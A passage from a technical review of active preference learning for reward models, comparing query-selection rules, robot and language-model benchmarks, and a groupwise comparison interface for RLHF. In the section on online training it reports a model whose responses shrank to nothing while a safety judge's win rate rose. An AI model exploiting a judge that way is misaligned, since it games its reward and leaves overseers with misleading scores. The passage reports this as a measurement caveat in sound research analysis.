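| 90 | 0.726 | 0.684 | 0.699 | 0.682 |
| 150 | 0.748 | 0.700 | 0.707 | 0.735 |

The balanced strategy finished slightly ahead of the algorithm, while the other two finished behind it. With one user and one data set, a lead of 0.013 means little. The algorithm's score fell by almost as much between the second and third rounds. Holm also used the same photographs for all three strategies. If he tried them in the order he reports them, he already knew the collection well when he came to the balanced strategy.

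In the digit experiment, people had an early advantage because they covered the data before the algorithms could. In Holm's study, the exploration strategy started poorly, and exploring the map brought no early advantage over the algorithm. Holm's model had little or no cold start, because it had already trained on a large general collection of images and on 40 wildlife photographs that a program had picked from 20 clusters.

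Kim and colleagues built the change of strategy into their tool, which ranks the cases but lets the expert decide when to switch. The expert uses it to check explanations of features, which are recurring patterns in a language model's internal activity. Other language models write the explanations, and the expert judges whether each one fits and, if not, what went wrong. The tool first lists typical cases, one from each of 20 or 30 clusters. After labelling those, she can switch to the cases about which the classifier is least certain. Once its predictions have settled, she can ask for cases where it is confident but two other classifiers disagree with it.

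Three experts used the tool on 16,384 features. Each gave between 138 and 168 labels in about two hours, and a classifier extended their judgments to the remaining features. Kim and colleagues compared the results with reference labels that one of them had assigned with the help of a language model. They used a score from 0 to 1 that counts rare categories as much as common ones. The experts scored 0.40, 0.37 and 0.41, only slightly above the 0.36 of a method that applied fixed thresholds without human judgment. Their combined labels scored 0.62.

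Nobody used the tool with random cases or with a free choice of cases, so we cannot tell from the scores whether the ranking helped. Scores were much lower for the labels that the classifier extended to other features (0.23 to 0.29) than for those the experts gave by hand (0.60 to 0.65). Kim and colleagues suggest that the ranking contributed to this difference, since each classifier had to generalise from a small set of mostly ambiguous cases. Combining the three experts' labels helped mainly because more of the features then had a label from a person.

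## Benchmarks of machine-selected comparisons against random ones

The labelling studies tested algorithms with very few labels, which is when algorithms perform worst, so the results are poor evidence that people would beat a good algorithm. Researchers in preference learning have developed better rules for choosing comparisons and tested them on robots and language models, with gains over random pairs that range from large to none.

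### How the rules score a pair

Consider again the delivery robot whose user gives speed a weight w and safety a weight 1 − w. Suppose the answers so far leave three candidate reward models, with w equal to 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. The program can show one of three pairs:

- a near-tie, where route A is 1 point faster and route B is 1 point safer
- a trade-off, where A is 6 points faster and B is 4 points safer
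- a one-sided pair, where A is 10 points faster and also 2 points safer

Each model k gives a probability pₖ that the user will choose A, and p̄ is the average of pₖ over all K models.

Uncertainty sampling picks the pair whose answer is hardest to predict. It scores each pair by the entropy of the answer, h(p̄), which is highest when p̄ is one half.

The maximum-difference rule instead picks the pair with the largest gap in estimated reward, |r(A) − r(B)|. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, note that this is better for finding good options than for learning an accurate model.

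Ensemble disagreement is the spread of the models' predictions, for example their standard deviation:

√((1/K) Σ (pₖ − p̄)²).

Mutual information is the same quantity as the expected information gain in the laboratory studies, here about the reward:

h(p̄) − (1/K) Σ h(pₖ).

The first term is the program's uncertainty about the answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain even if the program knew the true reward, because people answer close questions inconsistently. Researchers also call this rule Bayesian active learning by disagreement, or BALD.

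Fisher information measures how precisely an answer pins down the unknown weight. For one pair and one weight it is

p(1 − p) · x²,

where p is the current best prediction and x is the difference between the two options in the feature that the weight multiplies. Here that feature is speed minus safety, so x is 2 for the near-tie, 10 for the trade-off and 8 for the one-sided pair. The factor p(1 − p) is highest for a tie, while x² rewards options that are far apart.

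The table applies all five rules to the three pairs, using the middle model (w = 0.5) wherever a rule needs a single estimate.

| | Near-tie | Trade-off | One-sided pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of choosing A under the three models | 0.45, 0.50, 0.55 | 0.50, 0.73, 0.88 | 0.995, 0.998, 0.999 |
| Uncertainty (bits) | **1.00** | 0.88 | 0.03 |
| Difference in estimated reward | 0 | 1 | **6** |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.04 | **0.16** | 0.002 |
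| Mutual information (bits) | 0.005 | **0.087** | 0.001 |
| Fisher information | 1.0 | **19.7** | 0.2 |

Uncertainty sampling picks the near-tie, and the maximum-difference rule picks the one-sided pair. The other three rules all pick the trade-off, where one answer gives about as much Fisher information as 20 answers about the near-tie. All three models predict nearly even odds for the near-tie, so neither answer helps distinguish the models.

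With several features, Fisher information becomes a matrix, and a rule has to reduce it to one number. D-optimal design, a method from classical statistics, chooses the set of pairs that maximises the determinant

det(Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) xᵢxᵢᵀ),

where xᵢ now lists the differences in all the features of pair i. A larger determinant means a smaller region of plausible weights. Suppose speed and safety have separate weights. Two pairs that differ only in speed have a determinant of zero together, however informative each is, because they give no information about safety. If one of them differs only in safety instead, the determinant is positive. A program that ranks pairs one at a time and takes the top hundred can easily end up with a hundred versions of the same question, which D-optimal design avoids.

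In 2017, Christiano and colleagues ran their experiments both with pairs chosen by ensemble disagreement and with random pairs. On some tasks, choosing by disagreement made performance worse. Networks can disagree because they started from different random values or because a clip is unlike their training data, and a clip's novelty has little to do with what the person wants. The networks can also all agree on a wrong prediction.

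### Near-ties and unanswerable questions

The most extreme near-tie is a comparison of an option with itself. Every reward model gives each answer a probability of one half, so uncertainty sampling gives the pair the highest possible score, even though the answer provides no information. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2023), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning and Optimization*, prove that mutual information gives such a pair the lowest possible score, zero. They also point out that an older approach, which tries to rule out the largest possible share of candidate rewards with each answer, can generate these comparisons.

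An algorithm that builds its own queries can produce ones that people cannot answer. Settles's survey describes an experiment by Baum and Lang (1992) in which people labelled images for a neural network learning to read handwritten characters. The algorithm generated the images, and many were hybrids that people could not recognise as any character. An image halfway between two characters is a good query if a formula supplies the answer, but a person cannot tell how to label it. Most later systems avoid this problem by choosing from a pool of real examples. The *CRED* user study showed, however, that synthesised queries need not be confusing.

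The second term of mutual information helps avoid hard questions by lowering the score of pairs that the person would answer inconsistently. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık and others, 2019) introduced this approach for rewards that are weighted sums of features. The later paper extends it to a Gaussian process, a flexible statistical model that predicts a score for every option and estimates how uncertain each prediction is.

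Easy questions also take less time to answer. In *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback* (Hirota, Yang and colleagues, 2025), users spent longer on ordinary comparisons than on typing a comment about a single robot movement, partly because they hesitated when two movements were nearly equal.

The remedy depends on a good model of what people find hard. Bıyık and colleagues' formula assumes that difficulty depends only on the difference in reward, which is reasonable for golf shots. But two long legal opinions can differ greatly in quality and still be very hard for a non-lawyer to compare, and the formula would treat that comparison as easy.

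### When near-ties are worth asking about

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that near-ties deserve more attention than Fisher information gives them. Their goal is to predict the winner of every pair in a pool, which requires knowing only whether each difference in reward is positive or negative. If the plausible values for a pair's difference run from 1 to 5, the winner is already known, whereas a narrower range of −0.5 to 1 leaves it uncertain. D-optimal design considers only the width of such ranges.

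Their simpler algorithm therefore scores a pair by the width of the uncertainty on either side of the estimate, minus the size of the estimated difference:

D(z) − |estimated difference for z|.

The score is positive only while the winner is in doubt. In the two examples, it is 2 − 3 = −1 for the settled pair and 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 for the undecided one.

Zhao and Jun show how much this can reduce the number of queries when each of d pairs tests a separate preference. The difference in reward is 1 for every pair except one, where it is a small ε. A method that reduces uncertainty evenly keeps querying every pair until it has settled the closest one, which takes on the order of d/ε² queries. Their algorithm drops the easy pairs early and needs on the order of d + 1/ε². With ten pairs and ε = 0.1, that is 110 queries instead of 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

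However, about 100 of those 110 queries go to the pair that matters least. Choosing the wrong option there lowers the reward by 0.1, compared with 1 for any other pair. Someone who wants a good policy should usually leave the near-tie unresolved. In response to a related objection, Zhao and Jun argue that a reward model should capture the relative quality of all responses, not just pick a winner, but they leave open how its accuracy affects the final language model.

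### Experiments with robots

Bıyık and colleagues tested their rule with ten people who taught a robot arm a version of mini-golf. Each person gave eight targets different scores from 2 to 9, which the robot did not know. The robot could vary only the speed and angle of its shot. It asked each person to compare pairs of shots. Each person answered 15 questions for each of three methods, plus five random test questions, all in shuffled order. Two methods chose questions by mutual information, one with a Gaussian process and one with a linear reward. The third used a Gaussian process with random questions.

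| Method | Correct predictions on test questions | User's rating of the final shot (1–9) |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, selected questions | 0.74 | 6.9 |
| Gaussian process, random questions | 0.62 | 5.1 |
| Linear reward, selected questions | 0.62 | 3.4 |

Selected questions had a statistically significant advantage over random ones on both measures. They led to 37 correct predictions on the 50 test answers, compared with 31 for random questions, but the exact size of this gain is uncertain with so few answers. The ratings are stronger evidence because they measure how good the shot is, which is what the trainer cares about.

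The linear model did worst in the ratings even though an algorithm had chosen its questions. A linear reward can favour fast or slow shots and left or right ones, but its best shot always lies at the edge of the robot's range, so it cannot represent a preference for a target in the middle. Well-chosen questions could not correct this, and the choice of model affected the quality of the final shot more than the choice of questions did.

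In three simulated tasks (driving, tossing an object and swimming), actively selected questions also taught the Gaussian process faster than random ones. Bıyık and colleagues explain that this result depends on how they tested the model. They had generated the movements from random actions, so most were dull. The car moved slightly forward and back, for example, or the tossing robot missed the object. They therefore picked a varied set of movements for the test. If the test set is too large, it fills up with dull movements, and random selection can look as good as active selection or better. Random questions prepare a model well for cases drawn at random from the same pool, while active selection is useful when the trainer cares about cases that are rare in that pool.

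The rule was also slow, taking about 83 seconds in the simulations to choose one question from 1,000 recorded movements. In that time, someone who takes four seconds per answer could have answered about 20 random questions. The researchers cut the time to 0.12 seconds with a variant for trainers who only want the best movement. It always uses the current favourite and searches only for a movement to compare it with. The variant found good movements soonest in the driving and swimming tasks, although the original rule did better in driving by the end of the 200 queries.

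They also tried a fast method that compares the last winner with a new candidate, the best movement under a randomly drawn plausible reward. It did worse than both versions of their rule in driving and eventually in swimming. They suggest this may be because the two movements it compares tend to have similar rewards, which made the simulated user's answers noisier.

Hirota and colleagues applied mutual information to a different kind of query, in which the user watches a single movement and says how it should change, for example "move farther from the stove". In simulations, the reward model learned faster from movements selected this way than from random ones. The selection rule also did at least as well as two methods that used an ensemble of networks. The researchers suspect that the networks in their ensembles were too similar for disagreement to be informative, which may also partly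 explain Christiano and colleagues' mixed results.

With ten real users, the advantage nearly disappeared. Each gave feedback on 20 selected and 20 random movements of a robot arm that had to pick up a spoon without touching a pan. Average survey scores were 8.31% higher with active selection, but the difference in how users rated the robot's learned behaviour was not statistically significant. The pool contained only 32 movements. If neither method repeated a movement, the random set would share 12 or 13 movements on average with the selected set, so users would have judged mostly the same movements under both methods.

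Another study in the same project, with different participants, tested comments on random movements against comparisons of random pairs. Survey scores were 23.9% higher for comments, which also took users 11.3% less time per query. Since a comparison yields at most one bit, richer answers may offer more room for improvement than better-chosen pairs.

### Reward models for language

Shen and colleagues compared eight ways of choosing pairs of responses from language models, including random selection and all the rules in the table above except plain ensemble disagreement. They used two datasets, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness, and responses from three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. An existing reward model answered the comparisons in place of people. In each round, the program drew 500 prompts, assembled about 20,000 candidate pairs and selected between 125 and 1,000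 of them. They then trained the new reward model on all the answers so far. They tested how well it ranked 500 responses to each new prompt and how good its top choice was.

D-optimal design and a version that also takes earlier answers into account performed better and more consistently than the other methods. Both did best when the program chose small batches and retrained often. Frequent retraining is practical because retraining on 10,000 answers took only a few minutes.

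The formula for D-optimal design assumes a linear reward, but reward models for language are neural networks. Shen and colleagues therefore applied the formula only to the last layer, which computes the score as a weighted sum of features that the earlier layers extract. This makes the rule fast enough for a live interface, but its selections can only be as good as those features. They also ran the experiment in two dimensions, where the selected pairs can be plotted. Uncertainty sampling mostly compared points with similar rewards, and the maximum-difference rule compared extreme points with many others. D-optimal design spread its pairs out, often comparing several points with the same one.

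Comparing responses to different prompts further improved results for most methods, with the largest gain for uncertainty sampling. A reward model that supplies the answers can compare responses across prompts as easily as within one, because it scores each response separately. It is much less clear that a person can make such comparisons, for example between a good recipe and a good apology.

Zhao and Jun ran a similar test with real human labels, using a published dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. They kept the language model fixed and trained only a linear reward on top of it. Their algorithm chose 50 pairs at a time. Averaged over 50 runs, rewards trained on its choices predicted held-out preferences more accurately than rewards trained on pairs chosen at random or by four other rules.

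Among the other rules, D-optimal design did well early but improved little towards the end, while uncertainty sampling started slowly and finished close to Zhao and Jun's algorithm. Zhao and Jun explain that D-optimal design did not use the labels it collected, although their formula for it includes the current estimate of the reward, which depends on those labels. Bernard and colleagues found a similar shift with images, where covering the data worked better early and sampling near decision boundaries worked better later.

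The reward models then picked the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts, and two larger reward models judged the chosen responses. On average, the paper's algorithm did better than every alternative, but some of the differences could have been due to chance.

In a simulation by Zhao and Jun, uncertainty sampling did far worse than the other methods, including random selection. The simulation used 100 pairs with 15 features, and the 40 closest pairs all tested the same combination of features apart from the main preference. Uncertainty sampling used its queries on those pairs and learned little about the other combinations. Zhao and Jun's more elaborate algorithm did best. But the simulation ran to 20,000 answers, or 200 per pair, and treated every repetition as a fresh answer, whereas a person who sees the same pair again will often remember her earlier answer.

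### A negative result in online training

In these language experiments, selection improved a reward model while the language model did not change. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether selection also helps when the comparisons train the language model directly. It used an online version of direct preference optimisation, in which the current model writes several responses to each prompt, a judge compares some of them, and the model trains on the verdicts before writing the next batch.

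Oh and colleagues' selection method first keeps the prompts for which the model's responses are most unpredictable. It then picks the pairs of responses to those prompts with the largest difference in implicit reward, which measures how much more likely training has made a response. They compared this method with random pairs for four models: Gemma-2B, Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B. The judges were three open reward models (DeBERTa, which is weak; Skywork, which is strong; and Beaver, which specialises in safety) and three versions of GPT-5.

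The study measured two outcomes. The win rate is how often the judge prefers the trained model's response to the starting model's, so 0.5 means no improvement. The change in capability is the average change in accuracy on seven standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. Each result is an average over three runs. The table gives seven of the 27 combinations of task, judge and model, chosen to show how widely the results varied.

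| Task and judge | Model | Win rate, random | Win rate, selected | Capability, random | Capability, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, Beaver | Gemma-2B | 0.55 | 0.76 | −9.6 | +0.1 |
| Harmlessness, DeBERTa | Gemma-2B | 0.79 | 0.97 | −12.4 | −0.4 |
| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-1.7B | 0.85 | 0.66 | +0.5 | +0.7 |
| Helpfulness, Skywork | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.93 | 0.72 | −1.6 | −0.4 |
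| Following instructions, GPT-5 | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.55 | 0.49 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Following instructions, DeBERTa | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.81 | 0.44 | +1.1 | −9.4 |
| Following instructions, Skywork | Gemma-2B | 0.53 | 0.56 | −9.6 | −9.4 |

Random pairs gave the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations. Oh and colleagues conclude that selection offers little or no benefit, but selected pairs did worse than random ones in all six combinations with a GPT-5 judge. When the judge was GPT-5 itself, random pairs improved Qwen2.5-7B slightly, while selected pairs did not improve it.

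One cycle of generating responses, choosing pairs and updating the model also took about 20 times as long with machine-selected pairs as with random ones (181 seconds compared with 9).

The best argument for selection is that it sometimes prevented a collapse in capability. On the harmlessness task, Gemma-2B lost about 10 to 12 points of capability with random pairs and two of the judges, but almost nothing with selected pairs. The losses varied widely between runs. With Beaver as the judge, for example, the average loss was 9.6 points with a standard deviation of 15.9, about what we would expect if one of the three runs lost 28 points and the other two lost none.

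Selecting pairs also did not reliably prevent large losses. Average losses exceeded nine points in six combinations with random pairs and in three with selected pairs. On instruction following, Gemma-2B collapsed under both methods with Skywork as judge, while Llama-3.2-3B collapsed only with selected pairs when DeBERTa was the judge. Oh and colleagues suggest that selection may reduce variation in fragile settings, but they consider this benefit too small to justify the cost.

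The collapses also show why a high win rate can mislead. In one Gemma-2B run with Beaver as judge, the average response shrank from 206 characters to zero within 500 training steps, while the win rate rose above 0.7. An empty response is harmless, so a judge trained to reward safety could prefer it.

Oh and colleagues tested only one selection method, whose second stage is the maximum-difference rule. In the robot example, this rule picked the one-sided pair, which has the least mutual and Fisher information of the three. Pairs with a large difference do have advantages, since the judge's verdict is usually reliable and can correct a serious mistake when the model is confidently wrong. But Shen and colleagues also tested this rule, and it did worse than D-optimal design. Oh and colleagues' experiment is therefore good evidence against this method, which other researchers had proposed for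 language models, and weaker evidence against selection in general. They tested no methods that aim for varied pairs and no models with more than 7 billion parameters.

The computing time for selection might also matter less with human annotators. When a model is the judge, each answer takes little time, so selection accounts for most of the total. If each answer takes a physician several minutes, three minutes of computing per batch may be worthwhile for a useful improvement. But in most of these combinations, selection brought no improvement.

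### Why the results differ

The studies differ in several respects at once, so none of them isolates why their results differ. The most likely reason is how informative random pairs already are. If one random pair in ten is informative and the rest are worthless, a perfect selector needs only a tenth as many queries, but if eight in ten are informative, it saves at most a fifth. Random robot movements are mostly uninformative, so selection can help a lot. Oh and colleagues suggest that a modern language model's responses are varied and relevant enough for almost any sample to be useful, and that training mainly adjusts the style of a model that already has the knowledge it needs.

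The size of the pool matters for a similar reason. Shen and colleagues' program picked at most one in 20 candidate pairs, while Hirota and colleagues' users saw 20 of the 32 movements, which left only 12 to reject.

The quality of the uncertainty estimates probably matters too. For a Gaussian process with two features, or a linear reward on fixed features, formulas give the uncertainty of each prediction. For a whole neural network, a program has to use a rougher estimate, such as how much three networks disagree. The successful studies in language all simplified the problem by choosing pairs for a small reward model on top of features from a fixed language model. In Oh and colleagues' experiment, the language model itself kept changing, and its probabilities determined which pairs it would learn from.

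Some of the difference may also come from what the researchers measured. Shen and colleagues, like Zhao and Jun, tested the reward model's rankings and its choice among existing responses, while Oh and colleagues tested a language model after training. These measures don't always improve together, as Wu's experiment with flipped labels showed.

None of the three language studies asked people new questions. Model judges do not get tired or take longer over a near-tie, and the human labels in Zhao and Jun's dataset did not depend on which comparisons the program selected. These benchmarks therefore cannot measure how much time and effort an easier question would save a person.

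## Simulations and a user study: people choosing comparisons for a reward model

Kompatscher and colleagues asked people new questions under a time limit. Their simulation and user study of the circular chart appear to be the most direct test so far of human-selected comparisons for a reward model. But the chart lets users choose what to compare and also has them compare groups of clips instead of single clips. The results are hard to interpret mainly because the effects of these two changes are hard to separate.

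### How the chart works

To place similar movements next to each other, the program measures how alike two clips are. Each clip records joint angles and positions over time, and two clips may show the same movement at different speeds. The program therefore aligns them with dynamic time warping, which stretches or compresses parts of one recording to match the other. It then merges the most similar clips into small clusters and keeps merging clusters until they form a single tree.

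The chart draws this tree as a set of rings. Each segment of the innermost ring is one clip, and segments further out are larger and larger clusters. One click on an outer segment selects the whole cluster. The selected clips play in a second window, where the user can remove a clip that doesn't belong or move it to the other group. Coloured lines across the middle of the chart show past comparisons and their outcomes. The chart does not show the model's predicted rewards, because the researchers did not want to influence people's answers.

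Judging a cluster as a whole makes sense only if its clips deserve similar scores. Kompatscher and colleagues checked this in ten cases where they knew the true reward. Rewards varied less within the tree's clusters than within clusters on a t-SNE map, the kind of map Bernard and colleagues used for digits (p = 0.002). The segments don't show the movement, so users have to click on one to see what it contains.

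To decide which groups to suggest, the program extends ensemble disagreement from pairs to groups with the score

v_between / (r · v_within).

Here v_between is the average disagreement over pairs with one clip from each group, v_within is the average over pairs inside the same group, and r is the size of the larger group divided by that of the smaller. If v_between is 0.6 and v_within is 0.1, two groups of equal size score 6, while groups of four and two clips score 3. A high score means the reward models disagree about which group is better but largely agree about the clips inside each group.

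### From groups to training pairs

The Bradley–Terry model compares clips in pairs, so the program has to convert a judgment between two groups into judgments between single clips. Groups of m and n clips contain m × n such pairs, but the program uses only max(m, n) of them, drawn so that every clip appears at least once. Groups of five and three clips therefore give five training pairs instead of 15.

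Kompatscher and colleagues also tried using all the pairs, but the robots often got stuck in mediocre behaviour. The researchers attribute this to overfitting. The 15 pairs all repeat one judgment, but the reward model treats them as 15 separate pieces of evidence.

In this study, a comparison is one judgment by the trainer, and a preference is one of the training pairs produced by that judgment.

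The researchers first used the chart themselves to teach three behaviours that have no ready-made reward. They needed 601 preferences to teach a simulated robot called HalfCheetah to stand up and sit, and 616 to teach a two-legged walker to do the splits. Hopper learned a double backflip from 1,032 preferences collected in 34 minutes, not many more than Christiano and colleagues had needed for a single backflip. These demonstrations show that people can use the chart to teach complicated movements, but there was no control condition, so they don't show that the chart makes teaching faster.

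### Three simulated trainers

The simulation compared three kinds of trainer on six tasks, with five runs of each trainer on each task:

- The first trainer judged pairs on which the ensemble disagreed most (machine-selected pairs).
- The second judged groups of up to eight clips that had the highest group score (machine-selected groups).
- The third picked its own groups, spreading its comparisons evenly from bad behaviour to good (chosen groups).

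All three based their answers on the true reward plus random noise. The two group trainers skipped a comparison if the groups' rewards overlapped too much. The table shows the average true reward of the final policies after 400 comparisons, with the standard deviation over the five runs.

| Task | Machine-selected pairs | Machine-selected groups | Chosen groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (hop forward) | 1,221 ± 471 | 1,754 ± 851 | 2,053 ± 443 |
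| HalfCheetah (run) | 579 ± 195 | 1,372 ± 799 | 1,269 ± 1,583 |
| Walker (run) | 92 ± 155 | 118 ± 268 | 603 ± 642 |
| Reacher (touch a target) | −280 ± 110 | −239 ± 78 | −202 ± 49 |
| MountainCar (reach the finish) | 18,059 ± 389 | 18,363 ± 263 | 18,259 ± 261 |
| GridWorld (reach a square) | 762 ± 85 | 712 ± 23 | 770 ± 31 |

Chosen groups had a higher average than machine-selected pairs on all six tasks, and a higher average than machine-selected groups on four. Machine-selected groups beat machine-selected pairs on five tasks and lost on GridWorld. The caption to these results incorrectly gives four tasks instead of five for this last comparison, and the error remains in the journal version, *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for RLHF* (Kompatscher et al., 2025).

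Chosen groups won four of the six tasks, which is weak evidence that choice helps. If the two methods were equally good, chosen groups would still win at least four about a third of the time. Results also varied widely between runs. On HalfCheetah, the standard deviation for chosen groups was larger than the average. On Walker, where choice seemed to help most, some runs never solved the task.

To combine the tasks, Kompatscher and colleagues rescaled the rewards so that the middle half of the results ran from 0 to 1. They report that chosen groups did 69.34% better than machine-selected pairs, the figure given in the abstract. Machine-selected groups did 41.3% better than pairs, and chosen groups did 28.04% better than machine-selected groups.

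These figures are almost certainly differences on a common scale rather than percentages in the usual sense, because the two smaller ones add up exactly to the largest. If they were ratios, chosen groups would be only about 20% better than machine-selected groups, since 1.693/1.413 is 1.198. So the headline result is best read as a gain of 0.69 on the rescaled measure, where a gain of 1 would take a policy from the bottom quarter of the results to the edge of the top quarter.

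### Separating grouping from choice

The gain of 0.69 combines the effect of comparing groups with the effect of choosing them. The results for machine-selected groups make it possible to separate the two effects. In a second simulation, Kompatscher and colleagues gave every trainer the same number of preferences instead of the same number of comparisons. Average rescaled rewards were then 0.920 for chosen groups, 0.582 for machine-selected pairs and −0.003 for machine-selected groups.

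| Change | Gain with equal comparisons | Gain with equal preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping: from machine-selected pairs to machine-selected groups | +0.413 (p = 0.107) | −0.585 (p = 0.035) |
| Choice: from machine-selected groups to chosen groups | +0.280 (p = 0.256) | +0.923 (p = 0.0008) |
| Both together | +0.693 (p = 0.009) | +0.338 (p = 0.078) |

When the number of comparisons was equal, most of the gain came from grouping, but neither grouping nor choice had a statistically significant effect by itself. The test statistic for choice implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to 0.8, so choice might have helped a lot or hurt slightly. If the true gain from choice is 0.28, an 80% chance of detecting it would require about 180 runs per condition, rather than the 30 used here.

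When the number of preferences is equal, choice appears much more valuable. The difference between the two kinds of groups is the only clearly significant one in that column, because the p-value of 0.035 for another difference would not remain significant after correcting for three tests. The result suggests that grouping helps by producing more training pairs, while choice makes each pair more useful.

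However, the two methods took different amounts of effort to produce the same number of preferences. In the first simulation, 400 comparisons gave an average of 1,209 preferences with machine-selected groups and 690 with chosen groups. If those ratios also held in the second simulation, a trainer with machine-selected groups reached 400 preferences after about 130 comparisons. A trainer who chose the groups needed about 230, including those they looked at but skipped. Chosen groups may have done better partly because the reward model received more separate judgments. Kompatscher and colleagues call the equal-preference setting unrealistic.

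Judging from the 690 preferences, the simulated chooser often compared groups of similar quality, which the algorithm was unlikely to suggest. It had to discard many of these comparisons as too close to judge, but the rest covered the range from terrible to excellent in smaller steps. Kompatscher and colleagues think this gave the robots a more continuous signal of progress, as in their example of crawling forward compared with lying still.

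### A chooser with the answers

The simulated chooser selected groups by looking up their true average rewards, which no person can do. Kompatscher and colleagues argue, reasonably, that only the human trainer can perceive how good a group is, but a person has to watch the clips, compare them with an idea of the goal and remember the result. If clips last one to two seconds, as they did for Christiano and colleagues, watching 200 of them one after another takes between three and seven minutes. Participants in the user study had three minutes per round for choosing and judging combined.

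The description of the simulation also mentions noise only in the answers. The chooser used the exact rewards of two groups to select them, but could then apparently misjudge which was better. A person who misjudges clips will also misjudge which comparisons cover the range evenly.

The result is therefore an optimistic estimate for this way of choosing, but people might gain more by choosing differently. The simulation selected comparisons without regard to what the reward model had already learned. A trainer who sees a robot repeatedly fall at the same point can pick comparisons that address that fault.

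The strategy may also not need a person. A program could spread comparisons evenly over the rewards that the current model predicts, much as Bernard and colleagues turned people's labelling strategies into algorithms. The program would probably do worse than the simulated chooser at the start, because the model's early predictions would be poor. The simulation didn't include such a program, so we can't tell how much of the gain comes from knowing the true rewards and how much from the even spread.

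The simulation also didn't test randomly selected queries. All its machine-selected queries were chosen by the disagreement among three small neural networks, a rule that sometimes did worse than random selection in experiments by Christiano and colleagues. A person could therefore do better than that rule without doing better than random pairs or D-optimal design.

### Ten experts, one robot

In the user study, ten people who used reinforcement learning in their daily work trained Hopper once with ordinary pairs and once with the chart. Eight already knew about RLHF. Each had half an hour of training on the two tools, and the researchers balanced the order of the tools across participants. With each tool, participants gave feedback in seven rounds of three minutes. After every round, the models trained for about two minutes and produced new clips.

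The clearest result is that experts gave 86.7% more preferences with the chart than with pairs. Kompatscher et al. report each expert's count, and these average out to one preference every 6.2 seconds with pairs and one every 3.3 seconds with the chart. Nine of the ten experts gave more with the chart. One gave 202 with pairs and 584 with the chart, while the exception gave 235 with pairs and 226 with the chart. A paired t-test on these counts gives a p-value of about 0.001, so the increase is very unlikely to be due to chance, despite the small sample.

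However, this increase must come from grouping, because finding a comparison takes time, so letting people choose comparisons should by itself lower the number of answers they give in 21 minutes. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Faster Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a master's thesis on the same interface, reports the increase as 71.2%.

Grouping could also explain why the error rate was slightly lower with the chart (10.8% against 12.8%). Small errors in a person's impression of each clip partly cancel when she judges several similar clips together. Outliers add errors, because a bad clip in a good group gets the wrong label even when she judges the groups correctly. Kompatscher et al. had thought outliers might raise the error rate, but it fell, and they call for research on when it might rise.

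If choosing comparisons improves their quality, the trained robots should perform better. Their average reward was 1,043 with the chart and 648 with pairs. The chart produced the better policy for seven of the ten experts, but if the tools were equally good, it would still win for seven or more about 17% of the time. The chart also produced the four best policies, the best of which earned over 2,500. Without that policy, the chart's average would be at most about 880. The expert who trained it also had the second-best result with pairs, so the high reward was probably due in part to the expert's skill.

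Several experts ended up with worse robots after using the chart, even though they had given more preferences. Kompatscher et al. conclude that the chart takes skill and effort to use, and that people who work too quickly or too coarsely can produce more noise with it. Bernard and colleagues likewise found that some people choose items much better than others.

Even a significant difference in reward would not have isolated the effect of choice. Participants were told to follow the machine's suggestions two-thirds of the time, so they found only about a third of their comparisons themselves. The study therefore compared machine-selected pairs with a mixture of machine-selected and human-selected groups, and only the second condition included the overview of all the clips. *Better AI models by incorporating user feedback into training*, from the researchers' institute, the Finnish Center for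 Artificial Intelligence, gives a different impression. In it, Kompatscher credits the result to "giving people full control".

Nine of the ten experts felt more in control with the chart. The expert whose robot performed best said that comparing pairs was quick and less demanding, while the chart was better for finding good videos but took more mental effort. Twenty-one minutes is too short to show whether people would keep up this effort for the five hours of answering that Christiano and colleagues estimated for an Atari game.

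Kompatscher et al. advise using fewer than 200 clips per round, with attentive, well-trained users. They doubt that the chart would scale to language models, whose outputs can differ on thousands of dimensions. A more basic difficulty with text is that a person has to read eight essays one by one, but can see at a glance that eight robots have fallen over.

### Ranking clusters on a map

The idea of comparing groups came from CLRVis, an earlier system that used single images instead of clips. Zhang, Carroll and colleagues built it for *Time-Efficient Reward Learning via Visually Assisted Cluster Ranking* (2022). In each round, the trainer sees a t-SNE map of 2,000 states of the robot and can point at a dot to see a picture of that state. She draws loops around several clusters, each containing states that seem about equally good, then types their order from worst to best.

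CLRVis uses this ranking to generate every possible pair of states from different clusters. Five clusters of 20 states, for example, give 10 pairs of clusters with 400 pairs of states each, or 4,000 training pairs. Five clusters can be ordered in 120 ways, so the ranking contains at most 6.9 bits of information (log₂ 120). The rest of the information in the 4,000 pairs depends on the trainer's judgment that the states inside each loop belong together.

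Zhang and colleagues compared CLRVis with ordinary comparisons of single states on three tasks: making a robot arm reach a fixed point, HalfCheetah stand on its head and a swimmer curl into a horseshoe. They favored the baseline by assuming that each answer took three seconds and was never wrong. On the arm task, the baseline needed 3,345 seconds of human time to reach its best result, while CLRVis reached the same level in 1,330. On HalfCheetah, the times were 12,489 and 1,800 seconds, so CLRVis was about seven times faster. Both methods solved the swimmer task quickly.

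Most of these runs used a simulated person who, like Kompatscher and colleagues' chooser, knew the true rewards. The simulated person picked clusters at equal intervals from the worst to the best. To check that this was realistic, Zhang and colleagues had a real person do the arm and swimmer tasks, with three runs on each. With the real person, the robots learned about as well as with the simulated one on the arm task, and at least as well on the swimmer task.

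This check offers some support for using simulated choosers who know the true reward, but both tasks made that reward easy to see. In a picture of the arm, the reward is the distance between the tip and the target. Choosing clusters by quality would be harder with a running robot, where the reward depends on movement over time. CLRVis cannot handle such tasks because it shows only still images.

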